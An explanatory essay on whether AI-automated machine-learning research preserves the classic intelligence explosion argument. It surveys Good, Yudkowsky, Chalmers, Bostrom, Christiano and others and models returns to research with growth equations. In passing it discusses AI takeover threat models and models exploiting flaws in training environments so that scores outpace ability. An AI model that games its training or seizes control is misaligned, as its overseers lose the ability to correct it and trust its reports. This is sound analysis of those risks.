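# Does automated machine-learning research preserve the classic intelligence explosion argument?

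## What does the classic argument say, and what would it mean to preserve it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of ordinary progress happen in months or less. The idea is nearly as old as AI research, but for decades only a few statisticians, philosophers and internet writers took it up, because no machine could do much of the work of designing a better one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that those companies aim to automate the rest of their research too. The argument was originally about machines in general but is now about machine-learning research, and people who take it seriously disagree about whether its alarming conclusions still follow.

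### Good's argument and its descendants

The British statistician I. J. Good stated the argument twice. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, he imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that could start designing a better one. At that point an "explosion" would occur, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and the outcome would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Later authors mostly quote the second version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that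 Good's text only implies the repetition that makes this an explosion, in which each better machine designs a better one again.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Many quotations stop just before that condition. Retellings also tend to omit that he had a fairly definite machine in mind. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and would handle ordinary language well. In his main case, one machine designs another, though he allowed that a machine unwilling to build its own replacement could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

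Computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began, as Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The version most relevant here comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote of a "seed AI", a term he coined. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, defines it as a system that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, starting from minimal intelligence and ending beyond the human level. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued in December 2008 that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or run away ("FOOM") when applied to itself, with almost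 no chance of progress at anything like a human pace.

Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of this. Suppose each improvement makes possible *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − *k*), or two when *k* is 0.5, and progress stops. If *k* is 1 or more, progress never stops. Only a *k* very close to 1 produces a long, even climb, and nothing obvious would keep it there. But this calculation assumes that improvements come only from earlier improvements. As long as people supply much of the research effort and companies keep buying hardware, steady progress is weak evidence about *k*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the other side of the dispute, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

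In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into premises that a critic can deny one at a time. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning things like disasters, a lack of inclination, or deliberate prevention. His timetable is looser than the argument's reputation suggests, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the last step.

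Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ depends on what he called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is a poor candidate, because even a perfect copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Improving a machine-learning algorithm, or running it for longer, should produce a better system, so machine learning is a good candidate. Chalmers's list of ways the argument could succeed therefore already included the technology that laboratories now use.

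His last premise requires a chain of systems, each significantly more intelligent than its creator. The chain holds only under what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He listed several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation yields 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains would compound to a total of about 21 percent, too little for an explosion. Chalmers replied that the thesis need not hold forever. The argument survives if the thesis holds for a hundred steps or so and that many steps are enough to reach superintelligence.

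He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It works for any ability G that helps in creating systems with more of G, such as programming. If G can rise above the human level, it will explode, and any other ability H will rise with it *to the extent that H correlates with G*. So an explosion in the ability to do machine-learning research would spread to biology, persuasion or military strategy only to the extent that skill in that research brings skill in those fields.

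Chalmers distinguished this from the "speed explosion", an older idea about hardware. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers they improve, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is called singular growth because it would reach infinity at a finite date. Chalmers expected physics to prevent such growth, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

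Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known later treatment. Its subject, in the summary by Brundage (2015), is a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Bostrom put the speed of the approach to such a system into a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply the effort, but later the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows with the system's own intelligence. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence,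 intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down even though the system keeps getting smarter.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these versions come to something like this:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task.
2. AI will come to do that task as well as people do.
3. Better AI will do it better still.
4. Further gains do not get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.
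5. No other input, such as hardware, data or time, holds the process back.

So capability explodes.

Good stated the first and third steps outright and built the second into his definition. Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers the third step and much of the fourth, and Bostrom's recalcitrance also belongs in the fourth. The last step got the least attention. Good worried about raising the money for the first machine, and guessed that once ordinary human ability was within reach, doubling the cost might produce ultraintelligence. He did not ask what the successors would cost. Chalmers mentioned resource limits in a footnote and said that how they were classified would not matter much for his purposes. Yampolskiy is a partial exception, since he analysed how limits on computation restrict self-improvement.

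Recent authors give the inputs far more weight. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could prevent runaway progress from automated research. Hard-to-automate tasks count against the second step, and diminishing returns count against the fourth. Shortages of compute (computing hardware and its use) or data, and processes that take a long time, count against the fifth.

Some critics think the argument fails before that point. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is decent evidence that further gains in capability require increasing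 amounts of hardware. It is weaker evidence about the fourth step, which concerns the return on design effort, because better designers might find ways to need less hardware.

The argument does not depend entirely on the fourth step. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, observe that replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster once, without further acceleration. If the jump were large enough to fit years of progress into months, it would still count as an intelligence explosion, though a self-limiting one.

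### What people usually infer from the explosion

The five steps do not specify whether the rise takes a week or a decade, how many organisations take part, or who is in charge at the end. The classic literature has answers to all three questions, and those answers are why the argument frightens people.

The rise is supposed to be sudden. Good's reason, given in 1959, was that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having many superb ones. The rise is also supposed to happen in one place, because the first system to enter the loop gets far ahead before its rivals enter it, and to go unnoticed, because outsiders see few intermediate systems that might warn them. Alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match those its developers intend, must then succeed at the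 first try. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", a line quoted in *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review from 2025. If that try fails, the first system is strong enough to take over, meaning to gain control of the future against the wishes of everyone else.

The argument depends mostly on the rise being sudden. If the rise takes several years, rivals may keep up, governments have something to examine, and researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. The feedback loop alone does not guarantee a sudden rise, because a powerful loop can still take months per cycle. Good hoped that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers would lengthen the short transition and give people a chance to adapt.

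### How developers make a modern model

Whether the steps hold for today's AI depends on what "designing AI" now involves. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. They collect an enormous body of text and have the network predict each next piece, while a training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode a good deal of knowledge and skill. A further stage, called post-training, refines the model. In mathematics and coding, for instance, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks which attempts succeed, and training strengthens whatever produced the successes. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading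 new model takes about three months and that post-training takes much less.

The long training run comes at the end of the research. People first have to choose the data, network architecture and learning algorithm, which they do largely by training small models, comparing the results and extrapolating to the large one. Good choices raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same capability takes less training compute. A laboratory therefore has to divide its hardware among training, experiments and running the models it has already made.

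Automation makes that third use more valuable, because each running copy of a good enough model can do a researcher's work. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at this work, one leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if each system needs about as much compute as today's do. The companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

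AI can in principle do any part of the job that happens on a computer. It can propose ideas, write and debug code, launch experiments and read the results, and produce synthetic data and practice problems for the next model. It already does much of the coding, though it still fails at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. Computer work alone cannot manufacture chips, or get results from a slow biological experiment sooner than the biology allows. Davidson and colleagues therefore separate three feedback loops: software, chip design, and chip production, the last of which would need robots and new factories. The software loop has the shortest delays, and they expect it to start first.

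Automated machine-learning research typically produces a successor model. The AI doing the research changes the training recipe, and a training run uses that recipe to produce new weights. This differs from a seed AI editing its own source code, and people dispute how much the difference matters.

### Two camps, and the positions between them

Preserving the classic argument could mean that its five steps still hold when "designing AI" means machine-learning research of this kind, or that the sudden, local and uncontrollable outcome still follows from those steps. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

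Those who see the two arguments as the same hold that automated AI research keeps the feedback loop and its main consequences. Davidson and colleagues call AI improving AI software the classic scenario, and their central example of it is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues describe the same loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. On this view, the improvement can come through either a program's source code or a training run, as long as the AI systems produced in one round do the research in the next.

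Others think the details of how AI research is done change the argument's conclusions, even if some feedback remains. Collier argues this in her review. The systems Yudkowsky described around 2008 were hand-coded, and an AI that improved its own code would have had little use for extra hardware. Present systems need a great deal of hardware, and they have improved along fairly predictable curves. If that continues, she argues, tomorrow's models will be similar enough to today's that researchers can learn about them by studying today's, and humanity will have more than one chance. She expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on any particular architecture.

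Many people fit neither camp. Davidson and colleagues accept the loop but think an extremely sudden transition is unlikely, because every version of the loop has delays. Chan and colleagues take the explosion seriously enough to want governments to prepare now, but they allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, given how long experiments and supply chains take. Others doubt the explosion but still fear an AI takeover. Collier describes many safety researchers as far less convinced than MIRI that a single AI will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity, though they still see a real chance that AI systems will take over the world as they grow more capable and more embedded in economies and militaries.

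Yudkowsky said, in response to an earlier version of Collier's review, that he does not believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees. Without some radical discontinuity, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Her argument is strongest against the claim of certainty, since someone who thinks takeover is likely but not certain could accept her objection and still expect takeover even if AI improves gradually.

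## Is AI doing machine-learning research the same process as AI rewriting itself?

Some people wouldn't call it "recursive self-improvement" when an AI trains a successor instead of editing its own program, as a seed AI would. Most of the differences between the two processes don't affect the five steps, which only require AI to get better at making AI. They matter more for the sudden, local rise that people usually infer from the steps.

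### Yudkowsky's merging claim and Lermen's objection

In the 2008 essay where he predicted either a stall or "FOOM", Yudkowsky also explained why he thought self-rewriting was unlike any earlier kind of progress. He distinguished the metacognitive level, which is the process that builds the thinker, from the object level, which is the problems the thinker works on. In humans the two have stayed separate. Natural selection built the brain, and the brain invented science, which helped people make more discoveries, but no discovery has redesigned the brain.

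An AI that could program might merge its metacognitive level with its object level. Writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories would be an ordinary programming problem for it, and it would then use that algorithm in its own thinking. At that point, in a line Simon Lermen quotes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, "the AI's metacognitive level has now collapsed to identity with the AI's object level". Yudkowsky thought that trends from human history could not predict how such a loop would behave, since history contains nothing like it.

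Lermen doubts that today's systems can merge in this way, because they have no special insight into how they work. A seed AI that found its working memory too small for good research would edit it, but a large language model could make the same diagnosis and still not know which of its weights to change. It would have to do roughly what human researchers do, which in Lermen's account is mostly curating data, tuning parameters and improving the environments in which models practise, then checking whether test scores rise. He therefore reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. He thinks a fast takeoff is very likely in that case and finds the outcome of automated research harder to predict.

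He doesn't find this reassuring, because each generation would still be better at AI research than the last. He therefore expects rapid progress and, by default, an eventual loss of human control and the end of the world. He also thinks the original process may arrive later, if automated researchers discover more interpretable designs.

Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the objection. Replying to readers of the 2008 essay, he said that the AI he had in mind would know what each piece of its code did. Without that knowledge, he said, it would find rewriting itself harder, and human programmers would probably dominate its development. When another reader asked about people editing the genes that build their brains, Yudkowsky said he expected slow returns, because people understand so little about how genes affect brains and each generation takes 18 years to grow up. He would not have called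 that an intelligence explosion, though he thought its effects on society could be huge.

Automated machine-learning research falls between his two cases. Its practitioners understand their material about as poorly as the gene editors do, but they can test many variants and measure the results without having to wait years for children to grow up.

### Which differences affect the argument

Some current AI systems edit some of their own source code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers mainly by what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement while a system is in use. It includes agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, but most of a language model's ability is in its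 weights, which a harness edit doesn't change. Another 340 papers cover training on data or rewards that the system itself generated, and 139 cover systems that do AI research.

None of the five steps refers to source code, and choosing training data is as much an intellectual task as writing an algorithm. But the difference between rewriting code and training a new model matters for the last step, the claim that no other input limits the process. A program can often test an edit to its code with little compute, whereas new weights require a training run, and a large run needs a great deal of hardware.

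*Whether it changes itself or builds a successor.* In automated research, Chen and colleagues write, "Improvement compounds across systems, not within one." A test that Yudkowsky proposed in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) suggests that this does not weaken the feedback. He compared someone who buys one bond and spends the interest with someone who reinvests it. Only the second has a strong feedback loop. To tell the two apart, he suggested adding extra money and seeing whether the rate of earning rises substantially.

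He then applied the test to computer chips. A reader had claimed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years later would change the doubling time from 18 months to something like 19 or 17, which is weak feedback. The feedback would be strong if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they made, even if none of them edited their own minds. Chips six doublings ahead would then make them work 64 times faster, as seen from outside.

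AI systems that do the research to build their successors are in much the same position as those imaginary engineers. On this test, it makes little difference whether a system improves itself or a successor, because the important thing is how much a better model speeds up the making of the next one. The comparison is limited, though, because Yudkowsky's engineers only got faster. He said this left out the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, which is smarter minds.

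Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each help the next to grow, and that such a loop need not accelerate. He was right about that, but the objection applies equally to a seed AI, whose edits might also bring smaller and smaller gains.

*Whether it understands what it changes.* Lermen relies on this difference most. The third and fourth steps require better AI to keep finding improvements, but not to understand them. Human researchers have improved language models for years by trying things and measuring the results, without being able to interpret the weights.

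A researcher who can't see inside a system depends heavily on those measurements. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement has been strongest where a reliable checker exists, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and weakest where a model judges its own work. Training on self-generated material works in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but degrades where it can't. Lermen describes a possible failure over several generations, in which weaker models build practice environments for stronger models, which learn to exploit flaws in those environments. Scores would then rise more than ability, and the fourth step could fail.

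The survey covers only a sample of published papers, classified by one person, and the leading companies don't publish everything they do. It still supports a weaker version of Lermen's claim, that poor understanding makes the loop more likely to stall or go wrong, but it doesn't show that the loop can't run. Understanding matters more for how suddenly AI improves. A system that understood its own workings might make several large improvements in quick succession, whereas a system working by trial and error has to wait for each experiment.

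In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a small team in a basement, building an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. In most of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, by contrast, an automatic signal guides the improvement, but people check the outcomes and decide what to deploy. They found few fully closed loops, and the fewest among systems that do AI research. They consider such a loop most consequential when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better".

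The steps of the intelligence explosion argument allow AI to take over the whole job of research gradually, with people doing less of it each year, and allow rivals to each run their own feedback loop. The expectation that one system will get far ahead of everyone else is less secure, because ordinary research results tend to spread between firms.

### Soares and Christiano on what the loop would look like

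MIRI's critics have often asked why it spent so much time on recursive self-improvement if the idea was either obvious or irrelevant to modern AI. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger answered that the argument had been a response to other people's mistakes. Around 2008, many people thought that machines could never exceed humans by much. In their telling, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue as before even after AI joined the research, and Hanson thought that superintelligent machines could not outstrip the rest of humanity because power lies in culture. Recursive self-improvement was a conservative reply to all of them. Its important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed people, not that we should expect seed AI.

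Soares and Bensinger agree that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took over the field. In 2003 neither deep learning nor anything else worked very well. It was reasonable to think that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program to do the rest. They concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning would go, but they think its success only slightly weakened the argument. Their main update was that AI might become able to do catastrophic things, such as inventing dangerous nanotechnology, before it could do much to improve itself.

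They also count AlphaZero, a program that far surpassed human players at board games, as a vindication. It seems like weak evidence of foresight about research in general, because most research problems lack the perfect check on success that a board game provides.

One reader objected that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had announced around 2006 that it was seeking money to create recursively self-improving AI, so seed AI was a plan as well as an illustration. This is a fair correction to the account of MIRI's motives, but it matters less to the broad conclusion, which could hold even if the plan was poor.

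Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a more substantial reply in the comments. He agreed that AI would come to improve AI, and noted that Hanson had never denied this. He disputed MIRI's picture of how it would happen. Improving AI is one human activity among many, so he expected AI to surpass people at it at roughly the same time as at other activities. His rough guess was that AI would be superhuman at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. By the time AI was doubling the pace of that research, he expected similar systems to be producing about $1 trillion a year in other fields.

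AI systems would do research much as people do now, writing programs and running machine-learning experiments, perhaps in a rather "dumb" way, with many small trials. Firms could share the results much as they do today. Christiano thought MIRI was instead imagining a single innovation that sets off runaway improvement in AI while people still do most of the research and the world looks fairly normal. His own view implied a more continuous acceleration.

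Christiano also questioned an older reason to expect AI to be unusually good at redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had suggested that people are poor programmers, relative to their general intelligence, because they lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain that would perceive code as directly as the visual cortex perceives a scene. An AI with such a sense could gain an enormous advantage in AI design before it gained one in any other field. Christiano replied that actual code-writing systems learn styles and tools much like the ones people use, and show no sign of a new sense.

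He seems to have been right about the mechanism. But programming is now one of the things AI does best, partly because software can test code automatically. Chen and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. So AI can become especially good at work close to AI research without a codic cortex, though writing code is only part of that research.

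Soares answered that his view didn't depend much on recursive self-improvement. He argued that something fairly ordinary in natural selection had pushed humans past a threshold that chimpanzees never crossed, and that other processes then produced enormous gains. He expected similar shocks from AI. He wrote that self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge opaque model, so it might not matter until after the period of greatest danger. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had once conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, and apologised.

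This is a large concession about mechanism, and close to Lermen's position. If the expected shock comes from crossing some threshold in general intelligence, slow and well-documented progress in automated research is weaker evidence against a shock than it would be in Christiano's picture. But the feedback loop is also weaker evidence for one, and Soares has to defend the threshold mainly by analogy with human evolution.

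### Good's wording and the competing definitions

The simplest reply to Lermen is that Good never required a machine to edit itself. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could "design even better machines", which describes building a successor at least as well as a program changing itself. He had in mind a large neural network, which might have been no more able to inspect its own workings than today's models are.

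*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from Good to the present and shows where the narrower idea came in. Yudkowsky defined a seed AI in 2007 as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". That year the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself. Bostrom's looser 2014 definition had an early AI design an improved version of itself. In 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic applied the term to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Lermen is right that the meaning has shifted since 2008, but in some ways it has shifted back towards Good's definition.

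Good's wording therefore supports the claim that the five steps can apply to machine-learning research. But his machine already surpasses people at every intellectual activity when it starts designing, whereas a laboratory might automate AI research with systems that are still worse than people at many other things. The argument covers that case only in Chalmers's more general version, in which any ability that helps to create more of itself can explode. And because Good left self-rewriting out, his wording can't support a conclusion that depends on merging, such as a sudden rise that happens only because a system can read and rewrite itself.

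Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the broadest definition of "recursive self-improvement". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he applies the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether an AI improves its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode or soon stop. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said he thought recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

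A definition this broad makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, report that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean some feedback from a model's capabilities to model improvements. Some apply it to any such feedback, while others require growth faster than exponential or a process that runs without people. One person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has begun, another that it is years away, and both can be right. Clark himself distinguishes a "maximalist" sense, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI speeds up the laboratories' work, with gains that compound.

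The METR researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. This seems the better approach, because people can try to measure the strength of the feedback, while whether a training run counts as "self" improvement is partly a choice of words.

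### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who work on these systems mostly treat automated research as the start of the self-improvement loop. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and the rest were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews covered how automation might proceed, how companies would use it, and what the risks were.

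Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming and then takes on more of the research until it can work independently. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

They agreed much less about how far the process would go. In 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating many ideas is easy. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing" way people discuss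 self-improvement, as if it didn't exist today and someone would suddenly get it working. He thought it was much more gradual.

The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to agree to talk. The first author identified themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for some of the counts.

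The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI, until the process no longer needs people. Under that definition, building a successor is enough for an intelligence explosion. The answers show that many researchers find this version plausible, but they are poor evidence on whether researchers would accept Lermen's distinction.

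Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants suggested that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections fail, but also that believers are more likely to join those companies and that the companies have investors to impress. One participant said that academics risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" if they raise such scenarios.

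## How strong must the feedback be, and how strong is it now?

The fourth step of the argument requires better AI to find improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Researchers can therefore agree that AI will do AI research and still disagree about whether progress will then keep speeding up. Economists have a standard equation for comparing these two effects, which makes it fairly easy to work out how strong the feedback must be, but its current strength is much harder to estimate, partly because a few companies own the best data.

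### The condition for acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a toy example of how research can speed up or slow down as AI researchers multiply and ideas get harder to find. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two researchers then need three months and the next four need four and a half, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. If instead each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.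 The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress as a whole:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, which can stand for the number of AI researchers a given amount of hardware can run. Its rate of improvement, dA/dt, depends on research labour *L* and on *A* itself, while δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth in *A* forever. The higher β is, the faster the number of researchers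 has to grow to sustain it.

Full automation turns software into research labour. If *C* is a fixed amount of compute, then *L* equals *C* times *A*, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β), which rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

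Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whereas r here is the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, his r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

With those same values, each doubling of software quality takes 13 percent less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes about 5.2 and the third about 4.5. After about 42 months, software has improved 100,000-fold and is doubling ten times as fast as at the start. Less than five months later, the equation gives infinite software quality. Chalmers expected physics to prevent this kind of singular growth.

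If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes six months, the tenth takes about 11 months. Software still improves a thousandfold over these ten doublings, which take about seven years in total.

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one. They are right, because full automation means that AI supplies all the research labour, but it doesn't affect whether λ is larger than β.

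The best defence of Good's argument is that *L* may grow faster than *A*, because a more capable AI might contribute more to research than any number of extra copies of a weaker one. If research labour grew with the square of software quality, the condition for accelerating progress would be 2λ > β, which holds even with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5. Good's conclusion would then hold, but it would depend on an empirical claim about how much intelligence helps research.

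The value of r also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates, which depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and the difference is 0.2. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but the difference is 0.1, so the pace takes about twice as long to rise tenfold.

A low r also doesn't rule out a brief period of very fast progress after the one-off jump from replacing human researchers. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which software doubles within a month of full automation and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together.

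### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a field needs more and more effort to keep progressing at the same rate. Someone who predicts accelerating growth in machine intelligence has to explain why AI research would be different.

The general pattern is well established. Chan and colleagues accept that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains in AI that researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

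But this evidence mostly shows that β is above 0, while Thorstad's conclusion needs the much stronger claim that β is larger than λ. Chip research is a standard example of a field where progress has required ever more effort. Yet Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the recent r for chips at about 5, counting all the inputs to hardware research, and at about 3 for human thinking alone. On the first estimate, each doubling of the total effort produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to cancel the gains. There was still no runaway progress in chips, because people did the research and better chips couldn't be turned into more researchers.

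Automation would remove that obstacle. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the AI research workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

History also contains at least one long acceleration of this kind. According to Davidson and colleagues, the human population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it.

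Thorstad's objection is stronger if it is about how long acceleration can last. Everyone in this debate agrees that r must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve without limit on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could happen early. First, there may be little room left for improvement. If low-level code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient, however many AI researchers work on it. Second, AI may be able to improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. In either case, there would be a "growth spurt" and then a slowdown.

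AI may be especially prone to such spurts because it is best at improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a model run faster, and weaker at inventing new architectures, which take many. So the defenders' reply answers the claim that diminishing returns *must* prevent acceleration, and Chalmers already allowed that the process needed to continue only long enough to reach superintelligence. Nobody knows how many doublings of software that would take.

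### What the estimates of r say

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year, efficiency triples each year. If research effort also triples each year, r is 1. This method can already be used with data from human researchers, but it assumes that AI labour will behave like human labour.

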